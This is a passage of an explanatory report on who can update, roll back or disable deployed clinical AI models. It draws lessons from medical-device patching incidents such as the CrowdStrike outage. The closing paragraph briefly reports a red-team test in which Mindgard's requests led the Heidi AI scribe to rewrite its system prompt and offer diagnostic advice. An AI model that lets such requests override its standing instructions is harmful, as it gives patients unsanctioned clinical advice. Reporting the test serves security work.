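# Who can update, roll back or disable a deployed AI model in clinical settings

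## What a deployed clinical model consists of and who can reach it

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) models to estimate which patients are getting worse, mark suspicious areas on scans, predict discharge dates and summarise charts. A model takes in data about a patient and returns a score, a label or text. It becomes a *deployed model* once its outputs reach staff or patients in routine care, and the term also covers the settings and data feeds around it. The hospital that uses the model is the *deployer*, and often did not build it. A *vendor* sells the product. If the product counts as a medical device, a *manufacturer* is legally responsible for it, and may be the same company as the vendor. The computers that run the model may belong to another organisation.

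In the United States, most of these models reach staff through the electronic health record, the software that holds a hospital's charts, orders and results. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI inside the record in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 80% had models from their record vendor, 52% from another company and 50% had models of their own. These shares total far more than 100%, so many hospitals use models from more than one source, and different people may be responsible for two alerts on the same screen.

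### The layers behind one output

*Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (Afshar, Adelaine and colleagues, 2023) describes all the parts of the University of Wisconsin Hospital's screening tool for opioid misuse. In the *input data feed*, interface software copies each note a clinician files from the hospital's record system, made by Epic, to a rented machine in Microsoft's cloud. Every 15 minutes, *software code* on that machine extracts the text and turns its phrases into codes from a medical dictionary, with different codes for "heroin misuse" and "history of heroin misuse". The codes go into a neural network, whose *weights* (the numbers fixed during training) determine the prob­ability of opioid misuse it produces. When a clinician opens a chart, Epic's own cloud platform, Nebula, requests this score from the Microsoft side.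 If the score is high enough (the *threshold* is 0.05), an *alert* recommends a call to the addiction medicine team.

A change to any one part can alter the output, even if the others stay the same. The developers expected a threshold of 0.05 to produce 26 alerts per 1,000 hospital patients, and a lower threshold would produce more alerts from the same weights. A new edition of the dictionary could change the codes. If some notes stopped arriving, the network would still produce a probability, but from less text.

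Models that write text have two more layers, the prompt and the retrieved documents. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant that clinicians at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels open from inside Epic. The system places a prompt before the clinician's question, which includes the date, the clinician's name and role, and the patient's allergies, chronic conditions and medications. It then adds up to 20 signed documents from the chart, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and up to 10 recent documents from a regional exchange network. In the pilot, a physician noticed that the assistant left out pathology results. The hospital's data interface had not indexed them correctly, so changing the model's weights would not have fixed the problem.

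Rules about AI tend to attach to the weights all the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, make this point about companies that serve general-purpose models over the internet. Such a company can change the prompt, the content filter, the retrieval or the routing of requests between models, and the public name of the model stays the same. (A silent update is a change in behaviour that nobody discloses and ties to a named version and date.)

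### Update, patch, rollback, disable

An *update* is any change to a deployed model or its surroundings that can alter its outputs. A hospital analyst who raises a threshold has updated the model, and so has a vendor that ships new weights.

A *patch* is an update meant to repair a fault or a security weakness in software. People tend to test patches less than other updates, often with good reason. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, a 2025 study of one developer's product, the investigators ran a full calibration test after each change to the model's architecture but considered a repeat test redundant after a coding fix. Skipping the test is sensible if the fix leaves the outputs unchanged, but someone has to establish that it does, and in the Wisconsin chain much of the output depends on ordinary code.

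A *rollback* returns a deployed model to an earlier version. It requires a copy of that version, someone with access to it, and its settings. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, cites a commercial breast-screening model whose update changed the recall rate so much that the decision threshold needed recalibration. If a hospital later restored the old weights but not the old threshold, it would be running a combination that perhaps nobody had tested.

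To *disable* a model is to stop its outputs from reaching care, temporarily or permanently. This can be done without changing the model itself. In the Wisconsin design, staff could stop the outputs at any of at least four points: the alert, the script that runs every 15 minutes, the access token Nebula uses to collect scores, and the note feed. In each case the clinician would see no alert, but different staff maintain each part.

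### Ability, permission and duty

The question of who can switch off a deployed model combines three questions: who holds the login, the server or the files; who may act under the law, the contract and the hospital's own rules; and who has a duty to act. A party may be allowed to act without being required to. An analyst on a night shift may be able to hide an alert without having the authority to do so. A regulator may have the power to order a stop but no login. A vendor may have every technical means of restoring last year's version but no obligation to the hospital to do so.

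Permission to make an update and the duty to check it can also belong to different parties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) together with a device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. *From scanner to scalpel*, a 2026 article on radiology and neurosurgery, describes these plans and adds that many health systems leave key decisions about validation and oversight to individual organisations. So a manufacturer may have the regulator's permission to make a change, while a hospital that did not choose the date has to check it on local patients.

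Guidance from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the US certification programme for record software, makes record vendors accountable for information about the predictive tools they supply, including another company's tool that they offer as part of their product. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions*, vendors are not accountable for tools they do not supply, even if those tools' outputs appear in their software. Much of this duty will soon end. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that a rule effective December 28, 2026 removes the requirements on source attributes (descriptive facts about how a tool works) and on risk management for predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*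 notes that customer contracts and, where they apply, FDA requirements remain. The ONC duties were to inform and to manage risk, and they did not give hospitals a way to turn a tool off.

Ngwu (2026), in *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, proposes that the vendor supply updates while the hospital authorises local use and keeps its own record of the version in service. This is one surgeon's view rather than a finding about practice, but it includes a useful test of governance, which works only if someone has both the information and the authority to act. In the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 74% of hospitals named several entities as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. A dedicated committee was named most often (66%) and IT staff least often (41%). The question concerned evaluation rather than shutdown, and IT staff are still the people most likely to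 hold the logins.

### Software on the hospital's own servers

The Brussels assistant runs on a hospital server that cost $400,000, although Griot and colleagues think smaller models could do many of the same tasks on hardware costing under $50,000. The assistant's weights come from Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The assistant switches to a newer model only when hospital staff install it. They first try the new version in a test environment, on a public set of medical exam questions and on the hospital's own standard tasks. A group of physicians then uses it in real clinical work for a fixed period, whose length depends on the size of the change. After their feedback, the team releases the version to all users or rejects it.

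Physicians therefore first use the update on patients during their trial, before the general release. The hospital can stop the update at every step and can roll it back for as long as it keeps the old files. Alibaba cannot reach the core system, which runs without an outbound internet connection. Outside the core system, Epic's software issues the access token that opens the patient's data, and a Microsoft service searches the hospital's internal procedures. Control also makes the hospital itself responsible for meeting the safety, performance and quality management requirements for the assistant, which it notified to the Belgian medicines agency as an in-house medical device.

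A hospital that runs a commercial product on a local server is in much the same position, since the vendor delivers a new version and the hospital installs it. But if the vendor keeps a remote-maintenance login, it can install the new version itself.

Hospitals also run their own models on rented machines. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (2025) describes one that draws patient data through Epic's interfaces, runs on Microsoft's cloud and returns an alert to the health record. The hospital still decides which version runs, but the cloud host can withdraw the machines. The hospital's side may also be two organisations. In *DEPLOYR*, a 2023 framework from Stanford, the School of Medicine operates part of the infrastructure and Stanford Health Care, which treats the patients, operates the rest. Each prediction starts with a request from the health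 record, so the clinical side can stop the predictions by stopping the requests.

### A model inside the electronic health record

A hospital's own model can run on the record vendor's platform. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* (2024) describes a hospital team that placed its model for predicting discharge dates on Nebula, Epic's platform. The team configured and tested the model in a separate Epic environment, wrote the report that gathers the input data, scheduled a job to run the model every hour, and added the predicted date to the patient list. An update to such a model would go through the test environment and onto Nebula, and would take effect at the next hourly run. The hospital can hold back an update during testing. After release, it can stop the job, withdraw the input report or remove the date from the list, but it cannot keep the model running if Epic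 withdraws the platform.

Epic also supplies finished models, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores a patient's risk of sepsis. The vendor controls the weights of these models and releases new versions to customers. Depending on the vendor's release practice and the contract, a new version may wait for a hospital analyst to activate it, which lets the hospital stop it before it is used on any patient. Otherwise, the hospital can control only the model's job, inputs and display, and any threshold that the vendor lets customers set. The hospital can use these controls to disable the model but not to restore earlier weights.

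Ordinary clinicians usually cannot reach even these controls. ONC allows certified record software to limit decision-support functions to users the hospital identifies as having the necessary privileges.

There is less evidence about this arrangement than its importance warrants. Detailed accounts of deployment tend to come from hospitals that built their own models, but four in five hospitals with predictive AI use models from their health record vendor.

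### A vendor's cloud service

With a cloud service, the hospital sends data out and gets results back. In radiology, routing software picks the right images from the right examination and forwards them, and the results usually go to the archive where radiologists view scans. Once the vendor installs a new version on its own computers, that version processes the next scan to arrive, which may come from a patient who is being scanned at that moment.

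To stop the update before that point, the hospital needs the vendor to provide advance notice, a test copy, or a *pinned version*, a fixed, named version that the customer keeps using until it chooses to move or the vendor retires it. Without any of these, the hospital can only act afterwards, by setting the routing software to send nothing or by keeping the results out of the archive. Either step disables the model completely, so the hospital can use neither the old version nor the new one.

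Clinical advice assumes that hospitals have more control over updates than a cloud service gives them. Brady and colleagues warn that sites cannot assume the benefits of a manufacturer's latest version carry over to local practice, and they want hospitals to repeat local validation after relevant changes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (2026) warns that published evidence may not hold for a modified version. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) asks for documented approval of each update and the ability to suspend the system or roll it back. A hospital on a cloud service can usually suspend the system, but it depends on the vendor's cooperation for approval and rollback, so both have to be in the contract before they are needed.

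### A product built on another company's base model

Some vendors build a clinical product on a *base model*, a general-purpose model from another company, and send requests to that company or to a cloud host that serves the model. The supply chain then has up to four parties: the base-model supplier, cloud host, vendor and hospital. The hospital typically has a contract with the vendor but no account with the cloud host or base-model supplier.

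How an update takes effect depends on which model name the vendor's software calls. An *alias* is a model name that the supplier can point to a newer version without the customer changing anything. If the product calls an alias, the supplier's change can reach the next patient without any action by the vendor or the hospital. If the product calls a pinned version, the vendor can test the new model, adjust its prompt and choose a date for the change, and the hospital can ask to take part. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine suppliers. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned names, five documented a name that customers could pin, and only two published a central list of which version each alias currently pointed to.

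Pinning a version delays a model change only until that version is retired, and the retirement date can differ between companies serving the same model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until September 10, so a vendor on Bedrock had 143 more days to prepare a replacement. The host can also affect how a model behaves. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not have, so the same model can answer differently on each. These examples are not from clinical products, but a clinical product that calls the same services would be subject to the same dates and filters.

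The hospital can still disable the product by closing its link to the vendor. But it cannot keep the base model at a fixed version, restore an earlier version, or even identify which one is running unless the vendor provides that control or information. The Brussels assistant is also built on another company's base model, but its hospital avoids these problems because it holds a copy of the weights instead of relying on a live connection.

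### Who can update, roll back and disable

The table shows who is technically able to reach each layer, based on where that layer sits. Contracts, remote logins and local settings can change individual entries. "Device manufacturer" includes a vendor whose product is not legally a device.

| Party | Hospital's own servers | Inside the electronic health record | Vendor's cloud service | Product on another company's base model |
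|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Can disregard an output; cannot change or stop the model for others | Same | Same | Same |
| Hospital IT | Update, roll back, disable | Disable; update and roll back its own models and local settings | Disable, by stopping the data or hiding the results | Disable, by closing the link to the vendor |
| Record vendor | Can disable by cutting the link to the record | Update, roll back, disable | Can disable if data or results pass through the record | Can disable if data or results pass through the record |
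| Device manufacturer | Supplies new versions; installs them only with a remote login | Update and roll back if it maintains the model on the record platform | Update, roll back, disable | Update and roll back its own prompt, code and threshold; disable; restore an older base model only while someone still serves it |
| Base-model supplier | None once the hospital holds the weights | None, unless the tool calls its service | None, unless the tool calls its service | Update or roll back through an alias; disable by retiring a version |
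| Cloud host | None on hospital hardware; can disable a rented machine | Can disable if the platform runs on its machines | Can disable the machines | Update filters and serving settings; disable by retiring a version |
| Regulator | No technical access; acts through other parties | Same | Same | Same |

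## How update rights over connected medical devices have been handled

Hospitals had to settle who may change the software in medical devices long before they bought AI models. Pacemakers, infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners run on software, many connect to a network, and the manufacturer nearly always makes the changes. Most known disputes concern security patches, so they raise only part of the problem that AI models do, but hospitals have dealt with these disputes for much longer.

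### Why the manufacturer usually makes the change

The manufacturer of a connected medical device has the source code, the equipment to test new versions and, on many devices, the digital key required to install new software. Under US rules, anyone else who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use becomes a remanufacturer, with a manufacturer's obligations. A hospital engineer may well know how to install a Windows patch on the computer inside a scanner, but the manufacturer tested the scanner with one particular set of Windows files, and the hospital usually cannot repeat those tests.

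For a long time, manufacturers' staff updated device software by hand. *Security and Privacy Qualities of Medical Devices* examined US recalls from 2002 through 2010 and found 523 attributed to software. Of these, 428 mentioned a software upgrade, but only 13 mentioned that it would be available online. In most of the highest-risk recalls, a company representative visited the site or the device went back to the manufacturer. This was slow, but the hospital at least knew when somebody was changing a device.

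While a hospital waits for a patch, it can isolate the device on a separate part of the network, disconnect it, or replace it. Isolating or disconnecting the device leaves the fault in place, and disconnecting it can also remove a useful function. For example, *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates*, Abbott's 2018 letter to physicians about implanted defibrillators, describes two older families, Current and Promote, that could not accept the new firmware (the software stored in the device). A physician could permanently switch off the radio in these devices to keep attackers out, but that would also end remote monitoring by radio from the patient's home. Abbott advised against switching it off for most patients.

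Replacing a device removes the fault but takes years of budgeting, or surgery if the device is an implant. Phil Englert of Health-ISAC, which health organisations use to share security information, told HealthTech (2026) that hospitals should identify the risks of their older devices and include cybersecurity in their replacement plans.

### What US law requires of manufacturers

Until 2023 the FDA dealt with patches mainly through nonbinding guidance. Its December 2016 postmarket guidance separated vulnerabilities by whether the remaining risk to patients was controlled (acceptably low) or uncontrolled. For an uncontrolled risk, the FDA expected the manufacturer to tell customers within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60. As *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* explains, the FDA has repeatedly said that manufacturers are responsible for security updates and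 considers these updates routine, so they seldom need additional review.

Congress then made part of this policy a legal duty. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act took effect on March 29, 2023, according to FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. It covers "cyber devices", which include devices or software that can connect to the internet and be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023). A manufacturer that seeks permission to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also list the device's software components, so that a hospital or regulator can check whether a newly discovered fault in a widely used component affects the device.

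The section requires manufacturers to make patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities available on a regular, justified cycle. Patches for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks must be available as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The law firm Hogan Lovells traces this distinction to the 2016 guidance and notes that manufacturers should consider a vulnerability within the larger environment where the device will operate. The same fault can therefore be more serious in a monitor on a busy hospital network than in a standalone one.

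The FDA's current guidance on these duties, dated February 2026, gives recommendations on design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers submit before sale, and includes the agency's interpretation of section 524B (FDA, 2026). It replaced a June 2025 version. According to DLA Piper (2026), the changes were minor and mostly aligned the text with the FDA's new quality management regulation, so a manufacturer that followed the 2025 version has little new to do about patches.

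Section 524B mainly requires manufacturers to make patches available. It does not require hospitals to install them or manufacturers to ask before sending them, and it gives hospitals no right to write their own. It also excludes devices submitted for review before March 2023, unless a later change requires a new submission. The section can apply to a clinical AI model that counts as a device and can connect to the internet, but it covers only the model's security. Separate FDA rules cover changes to the model's clinical performance.

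Hospitals also need to know that a fault exists. Groups representing health care providers and patients told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that people had trouble understanding federal notices about vulnerabilities and that some did not know whom to contact for help.

### Abbott's pacemakers, 2017

In 2016, the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters published faults in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers, as Cardiovascular Business recounts. Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017. An attacker within radio range could in some cases make a pacemaker stop responding or send it unauthorised commands. The Star Tribune's *Abbott Labs rolls out patch for St. Jude-made pacemakers* (2017) reports that Muddy Waters had shorted St. Jude's stock, so it stood to gain if the price fell. The FDA nevertheless confirmed that the devices were vulnerable.

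Only Abbott could write the new firmware, and patients had to visit a clinic to have it installed. The American Hospital Association (2017) reported that the procedure took about three minutes and that 465,000 devices in the United States were affected. The FDA left the decision to physicians and patients. It asked physicians to discuss the risks and benefits at the next regular visit and to judge whether the update suited each patient. Fornell (2017) reports that clinics were advised to keep a copy of the device's settings and, for patients who depended on the pacemaker for every beat, to consider doing the update where staff could quickly provide temporary pacing.

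These precautions reflected a known risk. The FDA's notice, which BioSpace reprinted, gave failure rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. In those updates, 0.161% of devices had reloaded the previous version because the update was incomplete, 0.023% had lost their settings, and 0.003% had stopped working completely. At that last rate, about 14 of 465,000 devices would stop working. By comparison, nobody had reported a patient harmed by an attack.

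Abbott later published the results of the pacemaker update. About 0.62% of devices did not complete it and stayed in a basic back-up pacing mode until the company's technical staff intervened, after which each device either returned to the previous firmware or received the new version. Another 0.14% of patients complained of discomfort or unwanted stimulation during back-up pacing. Abbott reported no serious adverse events. The 0.62% covers every incomplete update, while the earlier forecast of 0.161% covers devices that reloaded the old version, so comparing the two does not show exactly how far off the forecast was. Even a three-minute patch for a well-understood device needed a working rollback, and clinics needed the manufacturer's help to use it.

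Most patients did not get the patch at first. Cardiovascular Business cites a study of 10,854 patients in which a quarter got it and a Canadian study of 155 in which 3.9% did. Younger patients, men and people with more recent implants were more likely to accept. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* treats the 25% as a success, because the alternative was surgery and no pacing failures occurred. The other three-quarters left the clinic with devices that were still vulnerable, which may have been a reasonable choice for many of them, given how unlikely an attack was.

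### Medtronic's programmers, 2018

A programmer is the console a clinic uses to read and adjust an implanted heart device. Two security researchers, Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, found that an attacker might be able to interfere with software downloads to Medtronic's CareLink programmers. The programmers used a private connection to reach the company's distribution network, but did not check that this connection was still in place before downloading an update. A false update could affect patients whose implants the programmer adjusted.

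Medtronic controlled both the software and the network. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a 2026 review of FDA safety communications, describes two ways to update the programmers, over the network or from a USB stick that a Medtronic representative plugged in. In October 2018, after the FDA approved the step, Medtronic disabled network updates for the affected models without needing hospitals' consent. Clinics that then pressed the update button got an error.

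Medtronic had switched off remote updates but left the programmers running. Clinics kept using them to read and adjust implants, but each update now required a visit. Few AI suppliers describe a way to stop updates while keeping a model running, although this would be useful to a hospital that trusts the current version more than the next one.

### WannaCry and the NHS, 2017

On May 12, 2017, the WannaCry ransomware used a fault in Windows to spread through computers in many countries, encrypting their files and demanding payment. Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows two months earlier, so the hospitals of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) could have installed the fix themselves on ordinary office computers.

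Medical equipment was harder to update. The UK's National Audit Office, which investigated the attack, noted that some scanners had an old version of Windows built in, that suppliers generally managed such equipment, and that local NHS organisations could not apply the updates themselves. A hospital that owned a vulnerable scanner and knew about the patch might still have to wait for the supplier to test and install it. In the meantime it could isolate the scanner, and during the attack many hospitals disconnected equipment to protect it.

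*Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the WannaCry attack led to nearly 20,000 cancelled appointments and cost the NHS £92 million. The National Audit Office found that most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, a supported system for which a patch existed, so the paper's explanation, that Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP, accounts for only a small part of what happened. Some hospitals had the right and the means to patch their machines but did not. Stricter instructions could have helped there, but not with equipment that hospitals had neither the right nor the means to patch.

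### Contec's monitors and the attack on Stryker

In January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FDA warned about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor made in China and also sold under other names. After an outside researcher reported the problem, CISA staff examined the firmware and found that the monitor sent patient data to a fixed internet address and could download and run files from it. CISA called this a backdoor. The security company Claroty thought careless design was more likely, since the address appeared in the product's manual, but the risk to a hospital is much the same in either case.

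Only Contec could supply new firmware, and the versions that CISA tested did not fix the problem, so the FDA addressed its advice to users. Hospitals that needed only the bedside display could unplug the network cable, turn off the wireless function and keep using the monitor. The FDA advised those that relied on remote monitoring, or could not turn off the wireless function, to stop using the monitor. The hospitals made the decision without Contec's consent, and they lost either the central view of their patients or the monitor itself. The FDA knew of no injuries.

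Stryker, a large American manufacturer of hospital equipment, reported a March 2026 attack on its corporate computers. Its devices had no reported fault, but some hospitals suspended their links to its online services as a precaution, including a service that carries heart tracings from ambulances to emergency departments. Other hospitals stayed connected. The hospitals could not inspect Stryker's systems, so each had to weigh a possible infection against the certain loss of a service.

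### The dispute over independent repair

By controlling the software, manufacturers also control who can repair a device. Many machines require a password, a service key or a special laptop to run a diagnostic test or accept a replacement part. If the manufacturer keeps these for its own technicians, the hospital's engineers and independent repair companies cannot finish the repair, even when the fault is mechanical.

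Manufacturers base their case on safety. They argue that they train their technicians on each model, follow a regulated quality system and report failures to the FDA, while independent repairers mostly do not have to. A badly calibrated pump or X-ray machine can injure someone without looking broken. Manufacturers add that wider access to service software would give attackers more ways in. This argument has become stronger as devices have been connected to networks, and past cases of false or intercepted updates give it some support.

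Hospitals reply that their own engineers already maintain a lot of equipment, often arrive sooner than the manufacturer, and charge less. They also point out that delays in repair harm patients. On security, they can answer that a manufacturer could give each engineer a separate login and record its use, which would be safer than a shared password. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to argue that independent repair is dangerous, because they sell service contracts.

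In 2018, the FDA found too little evidence to conclude whether independent servicing caused a widespread public health problem. Many complaints about bad servicing actually concerned remanufacturing, which changes a device rather than restoring it. The agency also considered independent repairers important to American health care. On that record, neither manufacturers nor hospitals have shown whether independent repair is generally safe.

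Copyright law is a further barrier because it prohibits even a machine's owner from breaking its software lock. In 2021 the Library of Congress, which can grant exceptions, allowed people to break these locks to diagnose, maintain or repair medical devices, and it renewed the exception in 2024. Two manufacturers' associations challenged the exception in court. It lets repairers get past the lock but does not require the manufacturer to provide the key or the manual.

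For AI models, the line between repair and remanufacturing matters more than the price of service. Replacing a worn cable returns a machine to its specification, but a hospital that retrains a vendor's model on data from local patients produces a model the vendor never tested. The manufacturers' argument applies much better to retraining than to replacing a cable.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

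The largest recent failure began in CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, rather than in a medical device. Falcon's *sensor*, a program on each computer, watches for attacks. Hospitals run it on the workstations and servers that staff use to reach patient records. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a new file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates* reports that more than 8.5 million computers crashed worldwide.

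Hospitals that deliberately stayed two releases behind on CrowdStrike's sensor still received the faulty file if their release was 7.11 or later, although customers had thought they could avoid this. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that customers could run the newest release or either of the two before it. This setting covered the sensor's code and the machine-learning models inside it, but not *Rapid Response Content*, a separate stream of files that describe suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike sent these files from its cloud whenever it saw a need, and the faulty file was one of them. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes such content as configuration data, neither code nor part of the operating system.

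The root-cause report traces the crash to a template that defined 21 input fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20. The template was added in release 7.11, in February 2024, to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The mismatch did no harm for months because the company's tests and its first files put a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never read the missing value. On July 19, a new file set an actual condition on field 21. The sensor tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and because this part of it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

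CrowdStrike's program for checking new files also assumed 21 inputs and approved the file. Four earlier files of the same type had worked without trouble, which made the company more confident. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* notes that these files had not gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates. They also went to all customers without a staged release, in which a few computers receive a file first and the supplier stops the release if those computers fail.

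The company withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had been switched off or offline. Many computers that had already crashed could not stay on long enough to receive the correction, so someone had to go to each one.

Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, describe that night at ECU Health, a nine-hospital system in North Carolina. Its first reports of crashing computers came at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. The executive on call heard at 3:40, and the command centre opened at 5:30. ECU counted 8,647 crashes among about 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, but staff had to repair 729 manually, by starting each computer in a restricted mode, entering a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and deleting the file.

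The record system stayed up. About a third of the 700 servers that deliver it and other applications went down, but they load a clean copy of their software at every restart, so they recovered quickly once that copy was sound. It also helped that few people were using the system at that hour and some servers were not yet in use. Nurses could use new mobile phones to give medication when the workstation beside them had failed. ECU recovered most devices within 24 hours, and Dennis and colleagues say that operations continued as usual. However, they work in the department that ran the response and did not measure delays or harm to patients, so their account is weaker evidence about patient care than about the recovery of the computers.

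*CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024), an advisory the American Hospital Association issued on July 19, reported delayed, diverted and cancelled procedures at some hospitals and little or no noticeable effect at others.

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) gives a national count of hospital disruptions. To detect ransomware, the team had already been scanning the public internet addresses of hospitals that use Epic's record system. After the CrowdStrike update, 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data (34%) showed a disruption. The team investigated 1,098 affected services and judged that 239 directly served patient care, including access to scans, fetal monitoring and portals for viewing records. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care or impossible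 to identify.

Tully and colleagues count 321 recoveries within six hours (58.1%) and 43 outages of more than 48 hours (7.8%). They describe both figures as counts of services, but the percentages match a total of 553, the number of hospitals their address scans had flagged.

CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science" in a statement to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. It objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows, had Falcon installed, or were really down. This is a fair criticism of any single entry on the list, and Tully and colleagues admit that they lacked confirmation from staff on site, but it does much less to explain the total. The researchers also tested the interfaces that other software uses to read patient records, and found an average of 6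 failures a day in the two weeks before the outage, 128 on the day itself, and about 10 a day afterwards. Coincidence is a poor explanation for that jump, so the total of 759 is best read as a rough estimate of a real event. It does not measure how many patients were harmed.

CrowdStrike's root-cause report said that customers could now choose where and when Rapid Response Content arrives, and that the company would release it in stages. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) also describes separate schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, and the option to pin a content version. According to the company's technical documentation, *default_content_update_policy*, customers can take each category of content early, take it at general release, delay it by up to 72 hours after general release, or pause it. They cannot pause the system-critical category, but they can delay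 or pin it.

These controls let the hospital decide when to install each file, a decision CrowdStrike used to make. The files help the sensor recognise new kinds of attack quickly, so a hospital that waits 72 hours lacks that protection in the meantime. A sensible arrangement would install each file immediately on a few unimportant computers, and in the intensive care unit only after those computers have run for some hours. Someone has to set up the groups and watch the first machines, which is probably easier for a large health system than for a small rural hospital.

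### What carries over to AI models

The most direct lesson is that a version setting may not cover every part of a system that can fail. Falcon's customers could delay updates to the part that contained the AI models, but the failure came through another part, whose updates they could not delay. Pinning a clinical model to one version can leave the same gap, so a hospital should ask which layers the pin covers besides the weights before relying on it.

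Staged release works less well for clinical AI models than for security software. A crash caused by a security update is obvious within minutes, so testing the update on a few hundred computers is enough to catch a bad file. A sepsis model that has become worse still produces scores in the usual format. The first hospitals to receive it would have to compare its scores with the old version's, or with what later happened to patients, and for a rare condition this could take months. A vendor that copied CrowdStrike's stages and expanded the release after a day without reported problems would learn very little about whether the model had become worse.

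Withdrawing a bad update does not undo its effects in either case. At ECU the damaged computers were easy to count because they had blue screens. If a faulty model ran for 78 minutes, or for a month, the vendor could restore the earlier version centrally, without sending anyone to the wards, but the hospital would still have to find the patients whose treatment had followed a wrong score. It could do this only if it had recorded which version produced each score.

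The argument for updating quickly is usually weaker for AI models than for security patches, which close holes that attackers may already be using. The NHS was harmed because it had not installed such patches. Many AI updates aim at better accuracy, a new feature or a lower running cost, and a hospital that delays one of these for a month keeps using the version it has already checked. Hospitals therefore have a stronger claim to hold back AI updates than they had with security patches, except when the update repairs a fault that is hurting patients or the old version is about to become unavailable.

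Abbott's consent process will not transfer to a cloud model, because patients cannot individually accept or decline its updates. Each pacemaker patient could consider the update with a physician, who then started it by hand, and three-quarters of the patients in the larger study could go without it. If anyone is to weigh the risks of a cloud update on patients' behalf, it has to be someone at the hospital with the authority to refuse the update before it arrives.

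Some AI models may even be easier to disconnect than devices were, although a cloud model cut off from the hospital shows nothing, while a Contec monitor taken off the network still shows a heart rhythm at the bedside. A ward cannot safely do without its monitors, but most wards treated patients without the model a few years ago. They could do so again as long as the hospital keeps the staff and habits that the model was meant to replace.

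## Updates that change what a model does without changing its code

A *behavioural update* changes a model's outputs without changing its program code. For example, someone might replace a file of weights, edit a prompt or change a number on a settings screen. Patches for connected devices usually reached hospitals as numbered software from the manufacturer, but a behavioural update can come from the vendor, the base-model supplier, a hospital analyst or a laboratory that replaces a blood analyser. The version number the hospital sees often stays the same.

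### The kinds of behavioural update

Retraining replaces a model's weights. The vendor retrains commercial models, and the hospital's data team retrains the hospital's own. Retraining normally produces a new file with a new version number, so a hospital that can see the number will know that something changed, but not which patients now score higher or lower.

*Recalibration* adjusts how a model's raw score converts into a probability, usually without changing the weights. If a model gives a group of patients a 30% risk but only 20% fall ill, the recalibrated version would show about 20%. Patients usually keep their risk ranking, but those near the decision threshold can cross it. Whoever maintains the conversion step, which may be the vendor or the hospital, can recalibrate the model. A version number that belongs to the weights will not change.

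Changing a threshold is even simpler, and an analyst in the hospital can often do it in a minute. The model's version number stays the same, so the hospital can trace who changed the threshold and when only if someone keeps a log of settings.

Editing a language model's prompt can change what the model does. Heidi is an Australian AI scribe that drafts clinical notes. The Otago Daily Times reported in 2026 that 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff used it in New Zealand's emergency departments. Its limits come from a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types. Such a prompt can tell a scribe to summarise what it receives and give no health advice. Mindgard, a security-testing company, typed a series of requests that led Heidi to rewrite these instructions. Heidi then offered diagnostic advice and other material that a scribe should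 refuse to provide.

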